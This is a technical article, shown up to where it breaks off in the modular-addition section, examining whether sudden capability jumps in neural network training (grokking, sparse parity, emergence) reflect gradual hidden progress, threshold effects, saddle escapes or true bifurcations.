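# Gradual Internal Change Behind Sudden Jumps in Neural Network Behavior, and Whether Such Jumps Are Bifurcations

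## Sudden jumps, hidden variables and the meaning of bifurcation

Some neural networks show no visible improvement on a task for most of their training and then master it in a short time. But researchers who examined the internals of such networks found quantities that had been changing steadily throughout the period before the jump. Such a jump resembles a *bifurcation*, which in mathematics means a qualitative change in a system's possible long-run behavior as some parameter passes a critical value. (The machine-learning literature more often uses the term "phase transition", and uses it loosely.) Whether the jump is a bifurcation depends on its cause, and several quite different causes are possible.

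A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. Each step computes the *loss*, a continuous number that grows with the network's errors, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. *Accuracy*, the share of examples the network gets right, usually plays no part in the update; people compute it to follow progress. Many runs add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weights θ then become (1 − λ)θ − η∇L, where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient (the direction of steepest increase), η the step size and λ the strength of the weight decay. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the network at one moment, and a *plateau* is a long stretch in which the visible score barely moves.

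Most of the detailed work concerns three cases. One is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs perfectly but stayed poor on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This late rise is called *grokking*.

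In *sparse parity*, the input is a long random string of plus and minus ones, and the label is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which ones. A guess with all but one of the positions right correlates with the label no better than a guess with none right, so finding only some of the positions does not improve accuracy. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, and almost all of them showed a long plateau and then a rapid fall in error.

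The third case comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). An *induction head* is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so after A B C A B the model predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes these heads as forming during a short period of training, when the model also gets sharply better at using earlier text.

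### What counts as hidden progress

Barak and colleagues introduced progress measures to test whether training on the plateau, where nothing visible happens, is just guessing at random until it finds the answer. If it were, the current weights would carry no information about how much longer the search would take. They therefore looked for single numbers, computed from the weights, that are "predictive of the time to successful convergence", because the existence of such a number would rule out random guessing.

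Nanda and colleagues adopted the term but defined it more strictly. Their hidden progress measures are "metrics that precede and are causally linked to the phase transition", and that also vary more smoothly than the transition does. The causal requirement excludes metrics that only predict the jump. For example, the distance the weights have moved from their starting values may forecast the jump very well without being part of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues set aside the overall loss of large language models on similar grounds, since its smooth fall does not explain why particular abilities appear. Establishing a causal link requires an intervention, such as *clamping*, which means holding part of the network's computation at a chosen value throughout training.

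Both definitions involve a number that comes from the network's internal state, changes before visible performance does and predicts when performance will change. This number is meant to track an underlying quantity, the *latent variable*, and can do so well or badly. The word "predicts" needs caution because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished network and then compute it for earlier saved checkpoints, when they already know how performance changed.

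### How a score can jump by itself

An experimenter sees the internal state only through a *readout*, the function that turns it into a score such as accuracy or loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the visible ability at time t as A(t) ≈ Ψ(P₁(t), …, Pᵣ(t)), where the P's are continuous progress variables and Ψ serves as the readout. Where Ψ is steep, A can jump even though every P changes slowly.

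Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is scored as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, exact-match accuracy is p¹⁰. That is 0.001 at p = 0.5, 0.03 at p = 0.7, 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.60 at p = 0.95. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points, and a test of a hundred questions would probably show no correct answers at p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25 points. Counting correct tokens instead would give average scores of 5, 7, 9 and 9.5 out of ten. The jump in exact-match accuracy is a *threshold crossing*, a sharp change in the readout as a continuously changing latent variable passes some value.

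This arithmetic became well known through a dispute about large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing grade for multiple choice. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic outputs by the approximate number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth climb. With more test questions, even the smallest models' exact-match accuracy was above chance. Their formula assumes independent tokens,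 which they admit is false, but the curves still have the right shape.

The argument was right about many published curves, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots results on two multiple-choice exams against the model's loss in ordinary text prediction, and finds that performance gets past guessing level only once that loss falls below a certain value. This is true of accuracy and of two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score.

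In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The clusters remained under a continuous error score, so thresholding alone does not explain them. The share of successes mostly rose gradually as the models grew. A curve drawn through one run per model size therefore jumps wherever neighboring runs fall in different clusters.

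*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous statistics of word length and vocabulary during training and reports that they change abruptly at the same moment. This is good evidence that the jump is not an artifact of one metric, but a fast, smooth change inside the network would look much the same. Barez and colleagues review this literature and conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

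Much of the dispute was about model size. A curve over model size compares separate networks, each with its own training run, so it doesn't follow any one network as it changes. Asking what kind of motion produced a jump only makes sense for a curve over training time, which does follow a single network.

### Attractors, saddles and a vanishing resting point

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes. A *resting point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to it. A *saddle* is a resting point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, so trajectories approach it, linger and leave. A *control parameter* is a quantity in the rule that is set from outside, not changed by the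 system's own dynamics. A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in the resting points or attractors as a control parameter passes a critical value.

The standard small example is dx/dt = r + x², with state x and control parameter r. When r = −0.25, the resting points are −0.5 and 0.5. Between them dx/dt is negative, so x decreases, and outside them it is positive, so x increases. The point −0.5 is therefore an attractor whose basin is everything below 0.5, and from any start above 0.5, x grows without limit. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, add a second variable with dy/dt = −y, which pulls every trajectory toward y = 0. The upper resting point now attracts along y and repels along x, which makes it a saddle, while the lower one attracts in both directions, which makes it a node.

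As r increases, the two resting points at ±√(−r) move toward each other, merge at r = 0, and no longer exist for any r above zero. This is the *saddle-node bifurcation*. A state that had been at rest at the attractor can then no longer stay at rest.

It does not leave at once, though, because for small positive r the speed r + x² is only about r near x = 0. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, integrates the equation and finds that x takes 2·arctan(1/√r)/√r to travel from −1 to 1. As r shrinks, this approaches π/√r, which is also the exact time for the whole trip from −∞ to ∞. At r = 0.01 the whole trip takes about 31 time units, of which about 25 pass with x between −0.3 and 0.3 and only about one passes after x reaches 1. Dividing r by four doubles this total. Researchers call the slow region the "ghost" of the vanished resting points, and *Ghost states underlying spatial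 and temporal patterns* (2024) treats the delayed transition as its main signature in time.

A system just past a bifurcation shows a plateau and then a jump, even though r is constant. No attractor appears or disappears at the moment of the jump. The bifurcation happens as r crosses zero, because x stays put forever when r is slightly below zero but eventually leaves when r is slightly above it. You can't see this change in a single run at one value of r.

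### Four explanations of a jump

A plateau followed by a jump can have at least four causes, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. One is a threshold in the measurement, as in the ten-token example.

Another is accelerating growth along a single smooth path. If dx/dt = x(1 − x) and x starts at one billionth, x stays below 0.1 for 18.5 time units, then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next 4.4. It is leaving a repelling resting point at 0, as a trajectory leaves a saddle, without noise or any change in a control parameter. On the plateau, the logarithm of x rises at an almost constant rate, and an observer can use it to predict how long the wait will be, so it is a very good progress measure in the sense of Barak and colleagues. The example also shows a weakness in asking for a "smoother" metric, since x and log x carry the same information but only log x looks steady.

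The jump may also be a *basin escape*, a chance move from one attractor's basin to another's while both attractors still exist. If x starts at −0.5 in the first equation, with r held at −0.25, added noise will eventually push it past the barrier at 0.5. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) compares this with what happens just after the resting points vanish. While the points still exist, at ±γ, the average wait grows exponentially with γ³/ε², where ε is the noise strength, so halving the noise quadruples the exponent. Just after they vanish, r is small and positive, and x makes the trip in a time of order 1/γ even without noise, where γ² is now equal to r.

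The remaining explanation is that an attractor appears or disappears, and it is the only one of the four that is a bifurcation. One distinguishing sign is *hysteresis*, in which the present state depends on whether the control parameter rose or fell to its current value. If x has moved to a distant attractor after r rose past zero, lowering r slightly below zero does not bring it back. Another sign is that an *order parameter*, a measured quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other, changes at a definite value of the control parameter.

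Noise helps distinguish a saddle from a ghost when their effects look identical on a graph. In simulations by Koch and colleagues, trajectories spent steadily less time near a saddle as noise increased. The time they spent near a ghost stayed constant while the noise grew a hundredfold, and halved only at a noise strength of around 0.1.

### Smooth change, and the question of which system

Gradual change inside a network does not rule out a bifurcation, because the normal way to reach a bifurcation is to change a parameter continuously. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016) works with a saddle-node bifurcation in which the parameter p falls from 1 by 0.0075 per unit of time. In the sign convention used here, the resting points exist for positive p, so both disappear when p reaches zero after about 133 units. A hidden variable that rises smoothly through a plateau might be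 the control parameter of a bifurcation, but it might equally be the x of the accelerating path, where there is no bifurcation.

It helps to know whether the hidden variable is part of the state or a parameter, which depends on the system being considered. In training, the state consists of the weights and any running averages the update rule keeps, while the control parameters include weight decay, step size and the fraction of the data used for training. As long as those parameters stay fixed, a drift of the weights is ordinary motion of the state. Finding a bifurcation of training in this sense requires comparing runs at different settings.

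Zhao's monograph considers an intermediate case, pairs of equations in which one variable changes far more slowly than the other. The slow variable then acts on the fast one almost like a changing parameter, and the fast one can lose its attractor partway through a single run even though the system's actual parameters stay fixed.

The running network is a different system from the training process. Its state is the activity passing through it, and its weights, which stay fixed while it runs, are its parameters. Consider a network of one unit that feeds its output back to itself, hₜ₊₁ = tanh(w·hₜ). With w = 0.9, every starting value fades to zero. With w = 1.1, zero is unstable and there are attractors near 0.5 and −0.5, so the unit can keep the sign of its starting value indefinitely. If training moves w smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1, the running network passes through a bifurcation at w = 1,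 even though the training loss may simply have fallen steadily.

The same change in a weight can therefore be a trajectory in one description and a sweep of a control parameter in the other, so the claim that "the network bifurcated" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which description is meant. Only one reading is possible for some networks. The transformer that adds modulo 113 takes in two numbers, computes once and stops. It has no long-run behavior of its own, so any bifurcation must occur during its training.

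## Solvable models: jumps without a bifurcation

For a few small models, we can write down and solve the equation that governs each weight. The resulting error curves have a plateau and a sharp drop, but the equations' fixed points do not move during training. Because the hidden variable is known exactly, these models can also help clarify what it means for hidden progress to be gradual.

### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

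The first model comes from sparse parity. Each input is a string of n bits, each ±1, and the label y is the product of the k relevant bits, whose positions form the set S. Suppose the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the guessed bits together and then by the label gives x₁²x₂²x₃x₄, which equals x₃x₄ because the squares are 1. This is positive on half of all strings, so the guess agrees with the label exactly half the time. The same is true of any other wrong set, such as 7, 8 and 9. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and all but the correct one score the same.

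Parity is hard to learn because it depends on several bits jointly. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one relevant bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which is learnable from a number of examples roughly proportional to the string's length.

A shortage of data does not explain the difficulty either. Twenty random examples are usually enough to rule out all but one of the 19,600 sets, and if the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the right one quickly. The difficulty is specific to methods that learn from averages. Theorists study these methods with the *statistical query* model, in which each query returns the average of some function over the data, with limited precision. Barak and colleagues explain that such a learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries when the noise in the answers is constant, and that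 the same bound applies to gradient descent when its gradients are imprecise.

### The Fourier gap

An average gradient still contains more information than the accuracy of a guess, because a nonlinear unit responds to many bits at once. Barak and colleagues begin with a single unit that outputs ŷ = max(w·x, 0), with all its weights equal to 1. They use the *correlation loss* −yŷ, which is low when the output is large and has the same sign as the label. The average gradient for weight i is then

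−E[y · xᵢ · 1{x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0}],

where E is the average over all strings and the last factor is 1 when the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels a factor and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the multiplication adds a factor, which makes k + 1. The gradient is thus the correlation between a majority vote and a product of bits, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones.

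With n = 51, k = 2, and bits 1 and 2 relevant, the gradient for w₁ is −E[x₂ · 1{…}], which is about −0.056 because x₂ is positive more often than not when the majority is. The gradient for w₃ involves x₁x₂x₃ instead and is about +0.001. One gradient descent step using the exact average gradient would move the two relevant weights up about fifty times as far as it moved the other 49 down. Before that step, the unit's output has no useful relation to the label.

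The general condition is the *Fourier gap*. The Fourier coefficient of a function at a set of positions is the average of the function times the product of the bits at those positions. A function has a γ-Fourier gap at S if, in absolute value, its coefficient at every set made by removing one member of S is at least γ larger than its coefficient at every set made by adding one position. If the function is the derivative of the unit's output, a gradient estimate accurate to within γ/2 in each coordinate will have its k largest entries at the relevant positions. For the majority vote, γ is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Since the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, roughly n^(k−1) examples are enough. In the 51-bit case, going from k = 2 to k = 4 shrinks the gap about 51-fold, so about 2,600 times as many examples are needed.

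*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) has a similar result for neurons whose derivative is a smooth bump instead of a step. A single such neuron identifies any k-bit parity from one round of averages if their error is below a constant times n^(−(k−1)/2). If the network has on the order of n^(k−1) neurons, the averages are enough even when their error does not shrink as n grows.

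### What the network theorem assumes

Barak and colleagues turn the gap into a convergence theorem for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), under the hinge loss max(1 − yŷ, 0). Its assumptions are fairly restrictive:

- k is even, and n is odd and large compared with k⁴.
- The first-layer weights start as random signs, and the units come in mirrored pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network starts with an output of zero.
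- The width is at least of order k·2ᵏ.
- Each batch contains on the order of nᵏ log n examples.

Under these conditions, the expected loss falls below any chosen ε in a number of steps polynomial in n, 1/ε and the width.

The theorem is restricted to even k because of a symmetry of the majority vote. Flipping every bit reverses the vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the vote and the product are uncorrelated. When k is odd, both k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so the signal is zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the runs on three-bit parity with 50-bit inputs, which produced many of the paper's training curves.

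The proof uses a special training schedule. In the first step the weight decay is 1, which erases the starting weights and leaves only a large multiple of the measured gradient. In the units the proof relies on, the relevant positions then have weights near 1/(2k) and the others have weights near zero. The width has to grow as 2ᵏ because a unit is useful only if its random signs line up on all k relevant bits. After the first step, only the output weights change. They learn to combine several units with different thresholds into a function that alternates in sign with the number of relevant minus ones, which is a convex problem.

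In the theorem, the relevant positions emerge in a single step, so nothing in it corresponds to thousands of steps of hidden progress. The batches are also much larger than those in the experiments. At n = 50 and k = 4, nᵏ is 6.25 million, while the experiments used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Taken literally, the constants in the full statement limit the theorem to strings of more than half a million bits, even for k = 2. The theorem is best read as describing how the required computation grows with n and k, and as proving that the starting gradient contains enough information to identify the relevant positions.

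Ordinary training could still use the same signal. If the weights barely move during the first few thousand small steps, the sum of those steps' noisy gradients approximates one large-batch gradient. Barak and colleagues propose this explanation but leave its proof open. To test part of it, they computed exact gaps by summing over all possible inputs, which is feasible for strings as short as 15 bits. Random uniform and Gaussian initializations often had gaps comparable to that of majority, and in a network with one sinusoidal unit the gap grew during training. I think this is decent support for the mechanism, although only on small instances.

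A later theorem, from *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), needs fewer examples in total but still uses large batches. The network's units compute zᵏ, and training updates each weight by the sign of its gradient, with gradients below a threshold set to zero. The derivative of zᵏ is k·zᵏ⁻¹, which contains products of at most k − 1 different bits. The average gradient for an irrelevant bit is therefore exactly zero at the start, so only sampling noise can obscure the signal. Each batch needs about n^(k−1) examples and the number of steps grows only as log n, so the total is also about n^(k−1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) for the theorem of Barak and colleagues.

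Parity does not always produce a plateau either. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, networks with 100 or 1,000 of these polynomial units improved from the start, and their error at first fell roughly in a straight line. The plateaus seen elsewhere must therefore depend on the network and its training as well as the task.

### The disjoint-PolyNet

Barak and colleagues simplified the network so that they could analyze it fully. Their *disjoint-PolyNet* divides the input into k blocks of n′ = n/k bits, takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the k sums together. They simplified the task to match, putting exactly one relevant bit in each block. The network still has to learn which bit in each block is relevant, but not how the relevant bits are spread across the string.

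Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, because no product containing an irrelevant bit correlates with the label. The relevant weight vᵢ in block i changes at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If every weight starts at 1, all k relevant weights stay equal to each other, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 this is dw/dt = w², whose solution is w = 1/(1 − t). The relevant weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity at t = 1. The irrelevant weights stay at 1.

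The error depends on how large w is compared with the noise from the irrelevant bits in its block. Let n′ = 10,001, so that each block has 10,000 irrelevant bits. Their sum is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 100. A block gives the wrong value for its relevant bit if this sum has the opposite sign to the bit's contribution and is larger than w in magnitude. Let q be the probability that the sum lies between −w and w. The final answer is wrong when an odd number of the three blocks are wrong, which has probability ½(1 − q³).

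| Time t | Relevant weight w | ln w | 1/w | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 49.97% |
| 0.971 | 35 | 3.55 | 0.029 | 49% |
| 0.990 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5.30 | 0.005 | 6.5% |
| 0.996 | 271 | 5.60 | 0.004 | 1% |

The error stays above 49 percent for more than 97 percent of the time it takes to reach 1 percent. It then falls from 49 to 1 percent in 0.025 time units. The training has no noise, and the equation's parameters stay fixed. The equation's only resting point, w = 0, is the same at t = 0.99 as at the start.

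Theorem 6 of Barak and colleagues generalizes this result. For k ≥ 3, the error first gets below 49 percent after at least 1 − O((n′)^(1−k/2)) of the time to perfect accuracy has passed. For k = 3, the remaining share should shrink as 1/√n′. The worked example is consistent with this, since the error reaches 49 percent when w is about 0.35√n′, which leaves about 2.9/√n′ of the time. The plateau is much less dramatic at modest sizes. With blocks of 101 bits, for example, the error reaches 49 percent at t = 0.71.

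The full theorem allows random Gaussian starting weights if the product of the relevant weights is positive, which happens half the time. If the product is negative, the relevant weights first shrink. Their squares decrease at the same rate, so the weight smallest in magnitude crosses zero first, which makes the product positive, and the weights begin to grow. The exception is when two or more of them tie for the smallest magnitude, such as when every weight starts at exactly plus or minus 1. The weights then keep shrinking toward a fixed point and never begin to grow.

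The results above assume training on the exact average gradient. For stochastic training with any batch size, even one, Theorem 7 guarantees an error below ε within about (n′)^(2k−1) log(1/ε) steps, up to further logarithmic factors. It assumes random-sign starting weights, again with a positive product, and a particular learning-rate schedule. For n = 30 and k = 3, the full statement gives over 17 million steps even before those factors. Barak and colleagues trained networks of other designs on problems of that size, and those networks succeeded within 100,000 steps, so the guarantee is probably very loose.

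### Gradual on which scale?

In the table, w looks no more gradual than the error does. It spends half the run between 1 and 2, then rises from 35 to 271 in the last few percent. But 1/w, which describes the same weight, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Whether the sudden jump appears to have steady hidden progress behind it therefore depends on which of the two someone plots.

If a quantity only rises, relabeling each of its values with the time when it occurred can make it look steady, and a similar relabeling can make it look abrupt. This is a serious objection to many claims of gradual hidden progress.

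The explanation for the jump in the disjoint-PolyNet also depends on the scale used for the latent variable, at least until there is a reason to prefer one. If the latent variable is w, the jump comes mainly from accelerating growth. Had w risen at a constant rate from 1 to 271, the error would have stayed above 49 percent for only an eighth of the time, so the flat start of the readout accounts for a small part of the plateau. If the latent variable is 1/w, there is no acceleration, and the jump is a threshold crossing in which 1/w falls steadily into the narrow range where the error is sensitive to it.

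One reason to choose a particular scale is that it can give a forecast. In the PolyNet with k = 3, 1/w equals the time remaining until the weight diverges, so a checkpoint with 1/w = 0.4 has 0.4 time units left. Such a forecast is useful only if the scale was chosen in advance and then works on new runs. For k = 3 it does work, because from any positive starting value w₀ (the same in every block) the solution is 1/w = 1/w₀ − t, with the same slope every time. The same scale fails for other tasks, since the quantity that changes linearly with time is ln w for k = 2 and 1/w² for k = 4. A researcher who chose 1/w by looking at three-bit runs, without a theory, would mispredict the four-bit runs.

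If progress means distance covered toward the jump, 1/w also measures it better than w because equal changes in 1/w shift the drop by equal amounts. Suppose someone stops the run, changes the three relevant weights together and lets training continue. Raising 1/w by 0.1 delays the drop by 0.1 units, no matter when it is done. Equal changes in w have very different effects. Raising w from 1 to 2 brings the drop forward by half the original run, while raising it from 100 to 101 brings it forward by only about 0.0001 units.

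Measuring progress by w is also reasonable, because w determines how well the network performs. The error depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, w divided by the standard deviation of the block's noise, which is meaningful even without any knowledge of training. So there are two reasonable scales, one for how good the network's internal signal is and one for how much longer training will take. A claim of gradual progress should specify which of these it is about.

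The time axis is also partly a choice, since progress per step depends on the step size. If the step size were proportional to 1/w², w would rise linearly with the number of steps, and most of the plateau in the error would disappear. The schedule in Theorem 7 is a milder version that divides each block's step size by the total size of the weights in the other blocks.

Some properties stay the same when the scale changes. Relabeling w with an increasing or decreasing function doesn't change the order of the checkpoints, so a quantity that predicts the time of the jump on one scale contains the same information on any other. Barak and colleagues needed hidden progress in this sense for their argument against random guessing. A smooth, reversible change of scale may also move the resting points to new numerical values, and a different step-size schedule may change how fast trajectories travel,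 but neither can create or destroy a resting point or turn a repelling one into an attractor. These changes can therefore affect whether a hidden variable looks gradual, but not whether the system has bifurcated.

### Two parts that are useful only together

The correlation loss has no minimum, which is why w runs off to infinity. A model with a proper endpoint needs only two numbers, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The network, such as it is, does well only when the product ab is close to 1. Gradient descent in continuous time gives

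da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

a and b each improve at a rate proportional to the other. When both are small, their gradients are also small, because improving one helps little while the other is near zero.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved these equations as part of a larger theory of such networks. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows the logistic equation, du/dt = 2u(1 − u). From a = b = 0.01, u starts at 0.0001 and the loss at 0.4999. The loss stays on a plateau and then drops along an S-shaped curve. It is about 0.49 at t = 2.3, 0.405 at t = 3.5, 0.125 at t = 4.6 and 0.005 at t = 5.7.

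If we hold b at 1 and let only a learn, still from 0.01, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a. This is the simplest form of clamping. Now a approaches 1 exponentially, with its fastest progress at the beginning. The loss at t = 2.3 is about 0.005, a hundredth of its value in the other run at the same time. The other run had a plateau because a and b each learn slowly while the other is small.

The resting points are the origin and the curve ab = 1, along which the loss is zero. Near the origin the equations reduce to da/dt = b and db/dt = a, so a small displacement with a = b grows as eᵗ, while one with a = −b shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. The origin is therefore a saddle. It exists before, during and after the drop, and would delay another run that started near it. The length of the delay depends only weakly on how close the start is to the origin: starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 2.3 time units.

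Because ln(u/(1 − u)) rises linearly throughout, the objection about scale applies here too, though changing the scale does not change the fact that the saddle is a saddle.

Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable data and starting weights, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into many independent copies of this model, one for each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs. The time needed to learn a pattern of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger patterns first, each along its own S-curve. The formula fitted reasonably well when they simulated a linear network starting from small random weights and a nonlinear network on the same task, but they warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

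In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) applied the same equation to parity. Their task combines five parity problems, each depending on three of 32 bits and appearing in the training data at a different frequency. In their model, the strength of each skill is a product aₖbₖ that follows a logistic curve, with rarer skills rising later. They fitted one extra parameter to a real two-layer network learning a single skill, and the model then predicted when the network would learn the others. But the model starts with the correct parity functions and only adjusts their strength, so it explains little about how a network finds the relevant bits, a process the fitted parameter stands in for.

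### Deeper products and longer waits

With three factors and the loss ½(abc − 1)², the wait before the jump is much longer. From a = b = c = 0.01, the product takes about 99 time units to reach one half, compared with 4.6 for two factors, but only about 2 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Near the origin each factor follows the PolyNet equation, dx/dt = x², so leaving that region from a starting size ε takes about 1/ε time units, compared with about ln(1/ε) for two factors.

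*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for a broad class of nonlinear networks with smooth units. How the time to leave the saddle scales with the small initial scale ε depends on the number r of layers that start at that scale, not on the total number of layers. The time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more. In the last case, the saddle can be so flat that the second derivatives of the loss at the origin show no downhill direction, so a researcher who checked only those might conclude that training had stopped for good.

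Their theorem requires some linear correlation between the label and the input. Parity of two or more bits has none, because each bit on its own is uncorrelated with the label. The theorem therefore supports the claim that leaving a saddle can produce a long plateau and a sharp drop in realistic networks, but it doesn't explain the plateaus Barak and colleagues observed on parity.

Saddles at the origin are common because, when all the weights of a multilayer network are zero, changing any single weight usually doesn't improve the output. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape from this point in networks of ReLU units. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) describes earlier work which found that training from small weights can then pass close to a sequence of further saddles, producing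 a loss curve that looks like a staircase. Several sudden drops in one run are therefore no better evidence of a bifurcation than a single drop.

A run near a saddle can also be on a plateau by one score but not by another. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) proves that, in deep linear networks with vanishingly small starting weights, accuracy goes through distinct stages while the network's output and the change in its loss remain tiny. This can happen because accuracy depends on which output is largest, not on how large it is. An output of 0.0001 with the right sign counts as correct, even though it barely changes the loss.

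### A sharp threshold in a parameter

So far every jump has taken place along a single run. A sharp change between runs with different settings looks like much stronger evidence of a bifurcation. A constructed variation on the disjoint-PolyNet (it does not come from any of the papers above) shows that this can mislead as well. Take k = 3 and add weight decay of strength λ to the relevant weight alone:

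dw/dt = w² − λw.

For positive λ there are two resting points, an attractor at w = 0 and a repelling point at w = λ. Any run that starts between them decays to zero, and any run that starts above λ grows without limit. If every run starts at w = 1, then w grows and the network succeeds when λ is below 1, while w decays and the network fails when λ is above 1. A plot of final error against λ therefore has a sharp step at λ = 1.

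Runs near the step also slow down, which people often take as a sign of a critical point. The weight diverges at t = ln(1/(1 − λ))/λ, which is 1.39 for λ = 0.5, 2.56 for λ = 0.9 and 4.65 for λ = 0.99. Divergence takes longer because the starting point gets closer to a resting point. For the three relevant weights together, this resting point is a saddle, so the delay again comes from a trajectory lingering near a saddle. The delay grows logarithmically as λ approaches 1, whereas the delay just past a saddle-node bifurcation grows as one over the square root of the distance from the bifurcation.

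The step at λ = 1 occurs because the boundary between the two basins moves past the value where the runs begin. The resting points keep their stability, with zero attracting and the point at λ repelling at both λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.1. The model's bifurcation is at λ = 0, where the two resting points meet and exchange stability (a *transcritical* bifurcation). For negative λ, which would mean weights that grow by themselves, zero repels and the point at λ attracts. An experimenter who varied λ from 0.5 to 1.5 would see the step without coming near the bifurcation.

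Applying the decay to all the weights would make the step less sharp. The irrelevant weights would then shrink too, and the error depends only on the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights. For λ above 1, this ratio levels off at λ/(λ − 1). With blocks of 10,001 bits, the final error would rise from 1 percent at λ ≈ 1.004 to 49 percent at λ ≈ 1.03. On most plots, this would still look like a sudden change at λ = 1.

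In the original version, the λ at which the switch between success and failure occurs depends on the starting value of w. It is λ = 2 when w starts at 2 and λ = 0.5 when w starts at 0.5. The exchange of stability, however, occurs at λ = 0 for every starting value.

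## Measures obtained by reverse engineering: modular addition

In the disjoint-PolyNet, the hidden variable is a single weight whose equation we can solve. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, and no single one of them measures progress. They therefore worked out how the finished network computes its answers, then measured how much of that computation was already present at earlier checkpoints.

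### The network and its training

The network reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It outputs 113 *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities of the answers. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

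The network has one transformer layer between input and output. Its four attention heads bring information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, and a block of 512 neurons processes that information.

The training set contained about 3,830 pairs, 30 percent of the total, and every update used the whole set. One epoch was therefore one update, and random sampling of examples added no noise to training. The optimizer multiplied the weight-decay setting of 1 by the step size of 0.001, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 percent at each update. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, long past the rise in accuracy at around 10,000.

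### Addition as rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, the *frequency*, it turns the number a into the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a adds exactly k full turns, which changes nothing, so the reduction modulo 113 happens by itself. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which converts each input token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
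2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these and combine the products into cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
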